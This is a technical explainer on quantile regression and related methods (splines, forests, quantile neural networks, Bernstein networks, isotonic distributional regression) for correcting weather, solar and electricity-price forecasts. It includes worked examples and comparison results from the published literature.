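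Koenker gives an example in which the weights differ. He modelled the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1971 to 2015, using the previous month's rate and its recent changes as predictors. Least squares gave the previous month's rate a weight of 0.99. Quantile regression gave it a weight below 1 at low quantile levels and above 1 at levels above 0.5. The distribution for the next month is therefore wider when the current rate is higher, which a single weight would not show.

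A flexible enough parametric model can sometimes produce the same shape. Koenker and colleagues drew growth charts from the heights of 2,305 Finnish children and compared quantile regression with a standard parametric method. That method assumes that a power of height is normally distributed at each age, and estimates the power, centre and spread as smooth curves over age. For boys aged 2 to 18, its default settings smoothed too much. Looser settings brought the charts close to those from quantile regression but made the parameter curves erratic.

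Straight lines cause two problems. First, lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, and on one side of the crossing a higher-level quantile falls below a lower-level one. In the wind example this happens only at negative wind speeds, so it does no harm, but other fits can cross within the range of real forecasts. Second, the 10th percentile in the table drops below zero for forecasts under about 0.6 m/s.

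Kocsis and Baran avoided predicting negative wind speeds by modelling the logarithm of the wind speed, after adding 0.01 m/s because zero has no logarithm. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the outcomes, so the 90th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 90th percentile, and the forecaster can convert each quantile back directly. Means generally can't be converted this way, because the average of the logarithms usually differs from the logarithm of the average.

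### Reading a list of quantiles as a distribution

Each estimated quantile is one point on the forecast CDF. In the example with a forecast of 12 m/s, the CDF is 0.1 at 9.1 m/s, 0.5 at 11.3 and 0.9 at 15.1. To find the probability that the wind stays below 12 m/s, the forecaster has to interpolate between the points at 11.3 and 15.1. A straight line gives 57%, while a step function, which stays at the last level reached, gives 50%. Estimating more quantiles brings the points closer together, so the choice matters less. Lipiecki and Weron's software uses step functions when it averages the probabilities of several forecasts.

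Kocsis and Baran estimated 50 quantiles, at levels 1/51, 2/51 and so on through 50/51. The sorted members of a calibrated 50-member ensemble divide the outcomes at the same levels, so the quantiles can serve as a corrected ensemble and be tested with a rank histogram.

Fewer quantile levels may be enough for users. *Methods for verifying quantile forecasts* (Bremnes, 2004) presents wind speed forecasts from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute as five quantiles for each lead time. At Torungen lighthouse, over 239 cases, the shares of observations below the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles were 8.3%, 22.7%, 54.1%, 76.2% and 92.3%. The middle quantiles were close to calibrated, but the outer ones were too near the centre, so the nominal 90% interval contained only 84% of the observations.

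Quantile regression leaves the distribution undefined beyond the outermost estimated quantiles. The wind forecast above gives a 10% chance of more than 15.1 m/s but does not specify how much of that 10% lies near 16 m/s and how much near 30 m/s. Estimating all 99 percentiles reduces the undefined part to 1% at each end. When Lipiecki and Weron's software averages probabilities, it sets the quantile at level 0 to minus infinity and the quantile at level 1 to plus infinity, which completes the distribution formally but does not determine how likely any particular extreme is. Their approximation to the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over the estimated levels, so it does not depend on the missing tails. Someone designing a structure for very rare winds would need a further assumption about the tail. A parametric fit already includes one, though it may be a poor one.

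### From economics to weather and electricity

Fitting lines by minimising absolute errors goes back to the 18th century. Koenker writes that Boscovich, and later Laplace, minimised the sum of absolute errors under the condition that the errors average zero. Edgeworth removed this condition in 1888, and researchers revived the method in the 1950s, when they recognised it as a linear program. This work concerned only the median. In *Regression Quantiles*, Bassett and Koenker (1978) extended the method to every other quantile level by weighting positive and negative errors unequally, and worked out how the estimates vary in large samples. Economists used the result mainly to describe differences within a population. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) uses the examples of chief executives' pay, spending on food and the weight of newborn babies.

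Taylor and Bunn (1999), in *A Quantile Regression Approach to Generating Prediction Intervals*, applied quantile regression to the errors of exponential smoothing, a family of business forecasting methods that average past values and give recent ones more weight. Theoretical formulas give the error variance of these forecasts at each lead time, or distance into the future, but they hold only if the smoothing method is the right model for the series. Taylor and Bunn kept only the idea that the errors depend on lead time. They collected the method's errors on past data and estimated the quantiles of those errors as functions of lead time, so they did not have to assume that the errors were normally distributed or that the smoothing method was optimal.

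Rain was the next problem, because many days have none. Friederichs and Hense credit Bremnes with first applying quantile regression to precipitation forecasts from a numerical weather model, in 2004. To handle dry days, Bremnes estimated the chance of rain with a probit regression, which passes a weighted sum of predictors through the normal CDF, and then used quantile regression to estimate the amount, given that it rains.

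The two answers combine by simple arithmetic. If the chance of rain is $p$, a share $1-p$ of the probability sits at zero. For any level $\tau$ above $1-p$, the quantile of the day's total is the quantile of the wet-day amount at level

$$\frac{\tau-(1-p)}{p}.$$

With a 60% chance of rain, the 40th percentile of total rainfall is zero, and the 90th percentile is the 83rd percentile of the wet-day amount.

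Friederichs and Hense (2007), in *Statistical Downscaling of Extreme Precipitation Events Using Censored Quantile Regression*, handled dry days within a single equation. They modeled rainfall as a hypothetical quantity that can be negative, with negative values observed as zero. Setting negative values to zero does not reverse the order of any two outcomes, so the $\tau$-quantile of the observed amount is $\max(0,\ \beta_{0,\tau}+\beta_{1,\tau}x_1+\dots)$. This method resembles the censored distributions in EMOS but does not prescribe a shape for the part above zero.

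The maximum makes the minimisation harder because the problem is no longer a linear program. In *A probabilistic forecast approach for daily precipitation totals* (2007), Friederichs and Hense approximated the solution in steps. They first estimated the chance of rain on each day and kept only the days on which the quantile should be above zero. For the 90th percentile, those are the days with more than a 10% chance of rain. They fitted ordinary linear quantile regression to these days, then repeated the fit on the days for which the first result was positive.

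They predicted rainfall from large-scale patterns of moisture, rotation and vertical motion in the air over western Europe, taken from a single run of a US weather model, and did not use a rainfall forecast. Only five years of those model forecasts were available, so they estimated the quantile equations on reanalyses (reconstructions of past weather) going back to 1948 or 1958. A separate statistical step translated the model's patterns into those of the reanalyses. At 50 stations in western Germany from 2002 to 2005, the rainfall forecasts had skill of 20% to 50% relative to the climatological distribution. Predictors can therefore be quite different from the quantity being forecast.

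Electricity companies usually have several competing point forecasts of tomorrow's price but no ensemble. In 2015 Nowotarski and Weron proposed quantile regression averaging, a linear quantile regression that uses all the point forecasts as predictors. At level 0.5, the regression finds the combination of forecasts with the smallest total absolute error. The weights may be quite different at other levels. For example, a model that anticipates price spikes well might have a large weight in the upper quantiles and almost none in the lower ones. Zaborowski and colleagues note that forecasters used the method successfully in the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition and that it has since become common in energy forecasting.

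The forecasts in a large pool tend to resemble one another, so the data may not determine their separate weights. Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron (2016) replaced the pool with its principal components, a few weighted sums of the forecasts that capture most of the variation among them. They found that this performed very well on British electricity prices and demand.

An even simpler remedy, known as the quantile regression machine, is to average the forecasts first and use the average as the only predictor. Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024), in *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, compared it with the original on German and Spanish prices. They used four point forecasts from the same type of model, with training windows ranging from 56 to 1,456 days. Using the single average was more accurate and faster to compute than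 fitting four separate weights, probably because forecasts from one type of model offered little independent information.

Lipiecki and colleagues estimated 99 percentiles for each hour of the day, re-estimated them daily on four calibration windows of 28 to 182 days, and averaged the four resulting distributions. This required solving 9,504 linear programs (24 × 99 × 4) for each day and market. Quantile regression was by far the slowest of the post-processing methods they tried, but it still ran on an ordinary laptop.

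With a weather ensemble, the predictors can be the individual members, their mean or their percentiles. As in EMOS, giving each member its own weight makes sense only if the members are not interchangeable. Using only the mean discards the information in the spread. Kocsis and Baran instead used the ensemble's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and related them to the outcome with smooth curves.

Even a linear equation in these percentiles can respond to the ensemble's spread. Suppose the fitted 90th percentile is 1.5 times the ensemble's 90th percentile minus 0.5 times its 10th. If those two percentiles are 9 and 7 m/s, the forecast is 10 m/s. If they are 11 and 5 m/s, their midpoint is still 8 m/s, but the forecast rises to 14 m/s. Including the median adds information about skewness, since it may lie closer to one of the outer percentiles than the other. EMOS with only the ensemble mean and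 variance cannot use that information.

### The assumptions that remain

Quantile regression still assumes a form for the relation between predictors and quantiles. A straight line may be a modest simplification at one quantile level, such as the median. Requiring straight lines at all levels at once is a much stronger assumption, which Koenker calls "a leap of faith onto the quagmire of global semiparametric models".

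If the true relation is curved, the fit still finds the straight line with the lowest pinball loss. Because the equation has an intercept, about the right share of all training observations lies below that line, which can hide the problem. For example, a forecast 90th percentile might lie above 96% of outcomes in light winds and 84% in strong winds, which averages to 90% if the two are equally common. Checking coverage separately for low and high forecasts would reveal the error, and more flexible equations can reduce it.

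The other assumption is that past errors resemble future ones. This is doubtful when the errors come from the data used to fit the forecasting model, because the model has already adapted to those data. Zaborowski and colleagues compared such in-sample errors with genuine forecast errors, using three forecasting models and four post-processing methods, including quantile regression. They rescaled the in-sample errors using the standard deviation that each model's formula gives for a new forecast. With that correction, the in-sample errors gave better results than the genuine forecast errors in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method.

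The same formulas extended the forecasts from one month ahead to as many as twelve. Each quantile's distance from the median grew in proportion to the standard deviation. If the standard deviation rises by half, an interval that extends 2 units below the median and 4 above it widens to 3 below and 6 above. The shape of the distribution comes from past errors, but the growth in its spread relies on the parametric model.

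Rescaling does not help when conditions change beyond what the training sample covers. *Calibration of DNI quantile regression*, a Spanish weather service presentation on direct sunlight forecasts, reports that quantile regression improved the CRPS of the ECMWF ensemble by about 20% at short lead times. It also warns of abnormal behaviour when the weather regime changes and the training data are not varied enough. In the invented wind example, a forecast of 25 m/s would have a 90th percentile of 30.7 m/s. If the training sample contained no forecast above 13 m/s, that figure would come entirely from extending a straight line beyond the data.

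## How do newer versions keep quantiles in order and capture nonlinear relations?

Linear quantile regression fits each quantile level separately, so a higher quantile can come out below a lower one, such as a 90th percentile below the 80th. This fault is called quantile crossing. Straight lines also describe many relations between forecasts and outcomes poorly. More flexible equations fit better, but their quantiles can cross more easily, so newer versions of the method have to deal with both problems.

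### Why separately fitted quantiles cross

Suppose that separate fits for the wind speed at a station give these two lines, where $x$ is the forecast in metres per second:

$$q_{0.8}(x)=1.0+1.1\,x,\qquad q_{0.9}(x)=2.0+1.0\,x .$$

For a forecast of 5 m/s, the 80th and 90th percentiles are 6.5 and 7.0 m/s, in the right order. At 10 m/s, both are 12.0. At 15 m/s, the 80th percentile is 17.5 and the 90th is 17.0, which is impossible because the wind cannot be more likely to stay below 17.0 than below 17.5.

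Crossing cannot happen at the mean of the training forecasts. To see why, write the pinball loss as $\rho_\tau(u)=\tau u+\max(-u,0)$, where $u$ is the observation minus the fitted quantile. For two levels $\tau_1<\tau_2$, let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the sums of $u$ over the training sample, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the sums of $\max(-u,0)$. Each line has the lowest total loss at its own level, so

$$\tau_1r_1+m_1\leq\tau_1r_2+m_2,\qquad \tau_2r_2+m_2\leq\tau_2r_1+m_1 .$$

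Adding the two inequalities gives $(\tau_2-\tau_1)(r_2-r_1)\leq 0$, so $r_2$ is at most $r_1$. The line for $\tau_2$ is therefore at least as high as the line for $\tau_1$ on average over the training sample. A straight line's average height over the sample equals its height at the mean forecast, so the lines are in the correct order at that point.

Away from the mean forecast, the fitted lines can cross. If the mean forecast in the example is 6 m/s, the lines are 0.4 m/s apart there. The gap shrinks by 0.1 m/s for each 1 m/s increase in the forecast and closes at 10 m/s. Sampling error in the slopes has a larger effect on the gap further from the mean. Lines for neighbouring quantile levels are the most likely to cross because their true quantiles are close together. A forecaster who estimates all 99 percentiles should expect some crossings at unusually high or low forecasts.

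More data reduce sampling error but don't correct a misspecified equation. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007) point out in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* that linear quantile equations can cross even with unlimited data if they are too simple and the predictors range widely. They regard such crossing as an obvious sign of misspecification and recommend a more flexible equation.

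### Sorting, constraints and built-in order

The simplest remedy is to sort the quantiles of each forecast. At 15 m/s, 17.0 becomes the 80th percentile and 17.5 the 90th. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this rearrangement, and they proved that it never moves the estimated quantile curve further from the true one, whatever the sample size or estimation method. If the true percentiles are 16.8 and 17.8, sorting lowers the total absolute error from 1.5 to 0.5.

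The guarantee covers the quantiles together, so sorting can still make one of them less accurate. If the true percentiles are 17.4 and 17.6, sorting raises the error of the 80th percentile from 0.1 to 0.4 but lowers the total error from 0.7 to 0.5.

Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, proved a similar result for forecast scores: sorting can only lower the pinball loss summed over the levels, whatever the outcome turns out to be. Suppose the quantile at level $\tau_1$ is $a$, the quantile at the higher level $\tau_2$ is $b$, and $a>b$. Exchanging them leaves the sum of the $\max(-u,0)$ terms unchanged and lowers the rest of the loss by

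$$(\tau_2-\tau_1)(a-b),$$

which is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 in the example. Sorting a longer list amounts to a series of such exchanges between neighbours.

Sorting the predicted quantiles takes almost no compute and works for every new forecast. But it only reassigns the values to different quantile levels, so if two predicted percentiles are both too high, they stay too high.

A second remedy prevents crossing during estimation. The forecaster fits all levels in one linear program, which minimises the total pinball loss subject to

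$$\beta_{0,\tau}+\beta_{1,\tau}\,x\;\leq\;\beta_{0,\tau'}+\beta_{1,\tau'}\,x$$

for each pair of neighbouring levels $\tau<\tau'$ at a chosen set of forecasts $x$. With one predictor and straight lines, it is enough to impose this at the lowest and highest forecasts that might occur, because two lines in the right order at both ends of a range are in order everywhere between. With several predictors or curved relations, the forecaster has to choose more points, and the quantiles may still cross elsewhere.

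Fakoor and colleagues note that such constraints add computation but can also improve accuracy by limiting how freely the estimates vary, so they may help when data are scarce. The constraints change the quantile lines over the whole range, whereas sorting changes only the forecasts where the lines have crossed. Where a constraint is binding, the two quantiles are equal. If these are the 80th and 90th percentiles, for example, the forecast puts the 10% probability between them on a single value.

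The third remedy is to use a model that cannot produce crossing quantiles. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a proposal that He made in 1997, the location-scale model:

$$q_\tau(x)=m(x)+s(x)\,z_\tau .$$

Here $m$ sets the centre and $s$, which must be positive, sets the spread. The numbers $z_\tau$ increase with $\tau$, so the quantiles do too. Unlike in a normal fit, the forecaster can estimate the $z_\tau$ from past errors. But only the centre and spread can change between forecasts, so the model could not reproduce the earlier wind example, in which the distribution was symmetric for a forecast of 4 m/s and skewed for one of 12 m/s. Most of the nonlinear methods below guarantee the order of the quantiles in less restrictive ways.

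### Penalised quantile splines

The smooth curves that Kocsis and Baran fitted to wind speed were cubic splines, which are made of cubic polynomials joined without kinks. If $p_{10}$, $p_{50}$ and $p_{90}$ are the ensemble percentiles they used as predictors, the quantile of the logarithm of wind speed at each level is

$$\beta_{0,\tau}+s_{1,\tau}(p_{10})+s_{2,\tau}(p_{50})+s_{3,\tau}(p_{90}),\qquad s_{k,\tau}(p)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}b_{k,\tau,j}\,B_{k,j}(p).$$

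The functions $B_{k,j}$ are fixed in advance, and only their weights $b_{k,\tau,j}$ need estimating. The curves can bend, but the equation is linear in the weights, so a linear program can estimate the weights.

With many weights, the curves could follow every accident of the training sample. Kocsis and Baran therefore added to the pinball loss a penalty on the third differences of neighbouring weights,

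$$\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{J-3}\bigl|\,b_{k,\tau,j+3}-3b_{k,\tau,j+2}+3b_{k,\tau,j+1}-b_{k,\tau,j}\,\bigr| .$$

The weights 1, 4, 9 and 16 have a third difference of 0, so their penalty is zero. If the last weight is 20 instead, the third difference is 4 and the penalty is $4\lambda$. The penalty therefore applies only to curves more irregular than a parabola. A small $\lambda$ allows wiggles, and a very large one reduces each spline to a parabola or something simpler. Because the penalty uses absolute values instead of squares, the problem remains a linear program, to which Kocsis and Baran added constraints against quantile crossing.

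The equation adds the effects of the three ensemble percentiles, so a given value of the 90th percentile contributes the same amount whether the 10th is high or low, at least on the logarithmic scale. A forecaster who suspects that predictors interact has to add a term for the interaction or use a method that detects interactions automatically.

### Quantile regression forests

A quantile regression forest finds past forecasts similar to the new one and uses their outcomes as the forecast distribution. Meinshausen introduced the method in 2006. Taillardat, Mestre and colleagues (2016) applied it to temperature and wind speed at 87 French stations in *Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts Using Quantile Regression Forests and Ensemble Model Output Statistics*. Their predictors were statistics of a 35-member ensemble. One version used only statistics of the variable being forecast, and another added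 other weather variables.

The forest consists of decision trees. Each tree starts with all its training cases in one group and splits them in two by a threshold on one predictor, such as an ensemble mean of 8 m/s. It uses the predictor and threshold that make the outcomes within the two groups as similar as possible, measured by their squared deviations from the group means. Each group then splits in the same way until a stopping rule applies, such as a minimum group size. The final groups are called leaves.

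Small changes in the training sample can change a single tree a lot, so the forest averages many trees. Each tree uses a random sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement, and considers only a random subset of the predictors at each split. Taillardat and colleagues used 300 trees with a leaf size of 10 for temperature, and 400 trees with a leaf size of 20 for wind speed.

To make a forecast, the forecaster follows the new predictor values down each tree to a leaf and averages the CDFs of the outcomes in those leaves. This amounts to giving past case $i$ the weight

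$$w_i(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{case } i \text{ is in the leaf of } x \text{ in tree } t\}}{\text{number of cases in that leaf}},$$

where $T$ is the number of trees. Suppose there are only three trees, and a new forecast reaches leaves with the outcomes 4 and 5 m/s, then 5 and 7, then 5, 7 and 9, where equal values refer to the same past case. The case with outcome 5 shares a leaf with the new forecast in every tree and gets a weight of (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.44. The cases with outcomes 4, 7 and 9 get 0.17, 0.28 and 0.11. The cumulative weights are 0.17, 0.61, 0.89 and 1, so the median is 5 m/s and the 90th percentile is 9 m/s.

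All the quantiles come from one CDF, so they cannot cross. The trees can also find interactions, because a split on one predictor may apply only to cases on one side of an earlier split on another. But the trees choose splits to reduce squared deviations, and a split does this only to the extent that the two groups have different means. If a predictor affects the spread of the outcomes but not their mean, as the variance of an ensemble can, this criterion does not systematically favor splitting on it.

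A forest cannot forecast a value higher than the largest outcome in its training sample. If the strongest wind in the sample was 22 m/s, the 99th percentile cannot exceed 22 m/s, however high the new ensemble forecast is. For the same reason, a forest never forecasts negative wind speeds. Linear quantile regression has the opposite weakness, since its lines extend beyond the data without limit. Taillardat and colleagues also note that forests need a large training sample. A forest has to find enough similar cases for each new forecast.

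### Neural networks that output quantiles

A quantile regression neural network has the same kind of hidden layers as the distributional regression network (DRN), but it outputs quantiles instead of the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Mayer and colleagues used one to convert 51 ensemble forecasts of solar power into 51 quantiles. One forecast came from an unperturbed control run and the other 50 came from perturbed runs and were sorted from lowest to highest. Training minimises the pinball loss over all the quantile levels, which share the hidden layers, so one network replaces 51 separate regressions.

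The pinball loss has a corner at zero, which can cause trouble for gradient-based training. A standard solution is to smooth the loss within a tiny distance of zero, such as $10^{-8}$. To limit overfitting, Mayer and colleagues set aside the fourth day of every five-day block and stopped training when the loss on those days no longer improved.

The average pinball loss over levels depends mostly on the central quantiles. For a standard normal outcome, the expected loss at the true quantile is 0.40 at the median but only 0.10 at the 95th percentile. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (Brettin and Zanna, 2026) weights the levels to offset this difference.

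Each output has its own weights on the last hidden layer, so the quantiles can still cross. Brettin and Zanna discouraged this by adding the following penalty to the training loss, with the quantiles $q_1,\dots,q_m$ listed by level:

$$\eta\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\max(0,\;q_j-q_{j+1}).$$

The penalty would be $0.5\eta$ for the pair 17.5 and 17.0, and it is zero for quantiles in the right order. It is easy to add to an existing network, but it acts only on training cases. *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) makes the same point about including non-crossing conditions in the loss, and uses an ordering step at prediction time that takes little compute and guarantees the order for every input.

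Other networks have the order built in. In one design that Brettin and Zanna tested, the network outputs the lowest quantile and then a series of numbers $h_2,h_3,\dots$, from which each further quantile follows as

$$q_j=q_{j-1}+\log\bigl(1+e^{h_j}\bigr).$$

The added term, the softplus function, is always positive. If the lowest quantile is 9 m/s and the next two increments are 1.5 and 2 m/s, the quantiles are 9, 10.5 and 12.5 m/s. The non-crossing network that Mayer and colleagues used is similar. It has an extra layer just before the output that allows only non-decreasing sequences of quantiles, and the layers before it can have any structure.

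*Comparison of statistical post-processing methods for probabilistic NWP forecasts of solar radiation* (2019) applied Cannon's neural network design to solar forecasts. The network takes the quantile level as an input, and its output is constrained never to fall as that level rises. One way to do this is to use increasing activation functions and allow only positive weights on the paths from that input to the output.

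### Bernstein quantile networks

Instead of a list of quantiles, a network can output the whole quantile function. Bremnes (2020), in *Ensemble Postprocessing Using Quantile Function Regression Based on Neural Networks*, wrote this function as a weighted sum of Bernstein polynomials:

$$Q(\tau\mid x)=\sum_{j=0}^{d}a_j(x)\binom{d}{j}\tau^j(1-\tau)^{d-j}.$$

The polynomials are the same for every forecast, and a neural network computes the coefficients $a_0,\dots,a_d$ from the predictors. Bremnes developed the method for wind speed forecasts 60 hours ahead at 125 Norwegian stations. The inputs were the 51 sorted ensemble members and an embedding for each station, as in the DRN of Rasp and Lerch. Training minimised the pinball loss averaged over a set of quantile levels. Because training is partly random, Bremnes repeated it ten times and averaged the coefficients.

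If the coefficients do not decrease from $a_0$ to $a_d$, neither does the quantile function. Its derivative with respect to $\tau$ is

$$d\sum_{j=0}^{d-1}\bigl(a_{j+1}-a_j\bigr)\binom{d-1}{j}\tau^j(1-\tau)^{d-1-j},$$

and every factor in the sum is then zero or positive. Bremnes's output layer did not itself enforce this order. Mayer and colleagues used a later version that does so by estimating the differences between neighbouring coefficients with the softplus function.

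A polynomial of degree 2 with coefficients 2, 4 and 12 gives the quantile function $2(1-\tau)^2+8\tau(1-\tau)+12\tau^2$, which has a 10th percentile of 2.5, a median of 5.5 and a 90th percentile of 10.5. The distribution has a longer tail on the right because the last coefficient is further from the middle one than the first is. Its lowest possible value is $a_0=2$ and its highest is $a_2=12$. Every Bernstein forecast has finite limits, but the network can change them with the predictors, so they may lie beyond any outcome in the training sample.

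The formula also gives the quantile at any level without interpolation. A higher degree allows more complicated shapes, including distributions with two peaks, but requires estimating more coefficients. Mayer and colleagues considered degrees from 6 to 15.

### Isotonic distributional regression

*Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2019) proposed a method that uses neither a distribution family nor an equation for the quantiles. It assumes only that when the forecast rises, no quantile of the outcome falls. Equivalently, the probability that the outcome is at or below any given threshold does not rise.

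Among all sets of distributions that satisfy this condition, the method finds the one with the lowest average CRPS on the training sample. The CRPS adds up squared errors over all thresholds, so the calculation can treat each threshold separately. For each one, it records a 1 for every case whose outcome is at or below the threshold and a 0 for every other case. With the cases sorted from lowest to highest forecast, these values should never increase. Where they do, the calculation pools the neighbouring cases involved and replaces their values with the average.

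Lipiecki and colleagues illustrate the procedure with four electricity prices, the second and third of which are out of order. The prices in this table, in euros per megawatt-hour, are invented but follow the same pattern.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Actual price | 12 | 31 | 25 | 44 |
| At or below 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At or below 25, before pooling | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
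| At or below 25, after pooling | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| At or below 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At or below 44 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the values at the threshold of 25 need pooling. Reading down the columns gives the fitted distributions. Cases 2 and 3 share a distribution with half the probability on 25 and half on 31, while cases 1 and 4 each have all of it on their own price. Pooling can also extend to more cases. If the first price had been 28, the values at the threshold of 25 would have been 0, 0, 1 and 0. Averaging cases 2 and 3 would give 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which still rises after the first case, so cases 1, 2 and 3 would all have to share the value 1/3.

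For a new forecast, the method interpolates between the CDFs of the two nearest training forecasts. A forecast of 35 lies halfway between cases 3 and 4, so the method assigns a 25% probability to a price of 25, 25% to a price of 31 and 50% to a price of 44. For any forecast above the highest training forecast, the method uses the highest training forecast's distribution. Like a forest, it therefore cannot forecast a value above the largest outcome in the training sample.

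Cases 1 and 4 also show that the method can be overconfident. With only four training cases, it gives a price of 44 a probability of 100% when the forecast is 40. In a larger sample, more outcomes are out of order, and pooling spreads the probability over more values. *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025) shows that, for a single ordered predictor, the expected estimation error, measured by average CRPS, shrinks at the rate $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of training cases. Eight times as many cases would cut the error to about a quarter.

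Henzi and colleagues proved that the solution also minimises the pinball loss at every level under the same ordering condition. Separate isotonic quantile regressions at all levels would therefore give the same distributions, whose quantiles cannot cross. The method has no settings to tune when there is only one predictor. Its CDFs are step functions, but averaging several fits can smooth them. On a simulated sample of 10,000 cases, Henzi and colleagues obtained better estimates by averaging fits to 100 random subsamples of 1,000 cases than by fitting the full sample once.

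With several predictors, one case usually counts as higher than another only if none of its predictors is lower. An ensemble with members 8 and 12 is lower than one with 9 and 13, but cannot be compared with one that has 9 and 11. As predictors are added, fewer cases are comparable and the condition restricts the fit less. If no two cases are comparable, each distribution puts all its probability on the outcome observed in that case. Lipiecki and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the method to each of their four price forecasts separately and averaging the resulting distributions. This worked significantly better than using the average forecast as the only predictor, although a single average had worked best for quantile regression.

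### Between no assumption and a fixed family

Each of these methods replaces the distribution family with some other structure. The table lists each method's assumptions about how the predictors relate to the outcome separately from its assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

| Method | Relation to the predictors | Shape of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic distributional regression | Higher forecasts go with higher outcomes | Steps at past outcomes |
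| Quantile regression forest | Cases that share leaves have similar outcomes | Steps at past outcomes |
| Linear quantile regression | A straight line at each level | Free at the estimated levels |
| Quantile splines | Smooth curves whose effects add up | Free at the estimated levels |
| Quantile regression and non-crossing networks | A flexible function set by the network's design | Free at the estimated levels |
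| Bernstein quantile network | A flexible function set by the network's design | A smooth quantile function with finite ends |
| DRN with a normal distribution | A flexible function set by the network's design | Normal |

The change from a free shape to a fixed family can be gradual, as in the Bernstein network, where it depends on the polynomial's degree. With degree 1, the quantile function is the straight line $a_0+(a_1-a_0)\tau$, so every forecast is a uniform distribution between $a_0$ and $a_1$. This is a parametric fit with two parameters, like fitting a normal distribution. With degree 8, the network has nine coefficients and can produce many more shapes, but the forecaster has still chosen a family of distributions, though a much larger one.

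## Which approach forecasts better when training data are plentiful?

Quantile regression looks most attractive when a forecaster has years of past forecasts to learn from, but results are mixed. It has clearly outperformed distribution fitting for solar power, done worse for electricity demand and performed about equally well for wind gusts. A large training sample should keep its estimates stable. As Kocsis and Baran argue, often no standard family of distributions describes a quantity well, so estimating the shape from data could give better calibration.

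Two methods can score differently because one assumes a distribution family and the other leaves the shape free. Scores can also differ because one method uses more predictors, such as temperature or cloud cover, or relates the predictors to the forecast more flexibly, for example with a neural network instead of a weighted sum. Only the first difference separates parametric fitting from quantile regression, but many comparisons change two or all three at once.

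### Solar power

Mayer and colleagues tested seven methods on seven large solar plants in Hungary, training on four years of data and testing on a fifth year. A physical model of each plant converted the 51 ECMWF weather forecasts for the next day into power forecasts at 15-minute intervals, which each method then corrected. Each plant had 68,000 to 70,000 daytime readings for training.

The table gives averages over all plants. Skill is relative to the raw ensemble, and the other figures are percentages of a plant's mean daytime output. Boosted EMOS builds its equations in steps, each time adjusting the weight of the predictor that helps most.

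| Method | Mean CRPS | Skill | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 21.33 | 0 | 7.63 | 36.14 |
| EMOS | 18.95 | 11.1% | 1.66 | 32.54 |
| Boosted EMOS | 18.96 | 11.1% | 1.53 | 32.40 |
| DRN | 18.58 | 12.9% | 1.97 | 33.22 |
| Linear quantile regression | 18.65 | 12.6% | 0.46 | 31.64 |
| Quantile regression network | 18.18 | 14.7% | 0.44 | 32.09 |
| Bernstein quantile network | 18.19 | 14.7% | 0.83 | 32.48 |
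| Non-crossing quantile network | 18.20 | 14.7% | 0.47 | 32.10 |

At every plant, one of the three quantile networks had the lowest CRPS. Their lead over the other methods was small but statistically significant. Between 06:00 and 16:00 UTC, when the plants produce most of their power, the mean CRPS was 21.42% for the quantile regression network and 21.92% for the DRN. The 95% confidence intervals, ±0.23 for each, do not overlap.

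The last two columns split the CRPS into parts:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution, which is closely related to sharpness, is higher when the forecasts distinguish better between situations with different outcomes. Uncertainty depends only on the observations and is about 49.8 for every method here. The DRN's resolution was better than the quantile regression network's by 1.13, but its reliability was worse by 1.53, so its CRPS was worse by 0.40.

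On mornings when the ensemble predicted a clear sky, the parametric methods issued narrow intervals, while the quantile methods issued much wider ones that extended towards low output. The wider intervals allowed for the clear-sky forecast being wrong, which made the quantile forecasts less sharp but better calibrated.

Suppose the sun is low and a solar plant can produce at most 60% of its capacity. If the forecast is for clear skies, output will probably be close to 60%, but it could be far lower if fog persists. A normal distribution is symmetric, so it can only cover the foggy outcomes by giving equal weight to impossible outcomes above 60%. Censoring it at full capacity does not help, because that limit is far above 60%. If most such mornings turn out clear, a narrow curve has the better average CRPS, even though it misses the foggy outcomes. Quantile regression can account for them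 by lowering the 5th percentile without changing the 95th.

The scores at individual quantile levels fit this explanation. The DRN matched the quantile networks between about the 20th and 70th percentiles and did slightly worse towards the extremes. Its median forecasts were also about as accurate, with errors mostly within the 95% confidence bounds for the quantile regression network's errors. A plant operator who needs only a central forecast would therefore gain little from leaving the distribution's shape unconstrained.

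Skewness may also explain a difference in bias. The raw ensemble overestimated power by 9.8% of mean output, EMOS by 5.2%, the DRN by 3.5% and linear quantile regression by only 2.1%. If outcomes have a long lower tail, their mean lies below their median, so a symmetric curve centred near the median overestimates the mean.

### How fair the solar comparison was

EMOS and linear quantile regression differed in their predictors and training data as well as in the distribution family. EMOS had five coefficients, and its predictors were the control forecast and the mean and variance of the other 50 members. Mayer and colleagues fitted it separately for each quarter-hour of the day, so each fit had at most 1,460 training cases. Linear quantile regression had a weight for each of the 51 sorted members and pooled all times of day. Boosted EMOS also pooled all times of day and scored the same as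 EMOS, so pooling probably made little difference. This evidence is inconclusive because boosted EMOS also used maximum likelihood estimation instead of minimum CRPS estimation.

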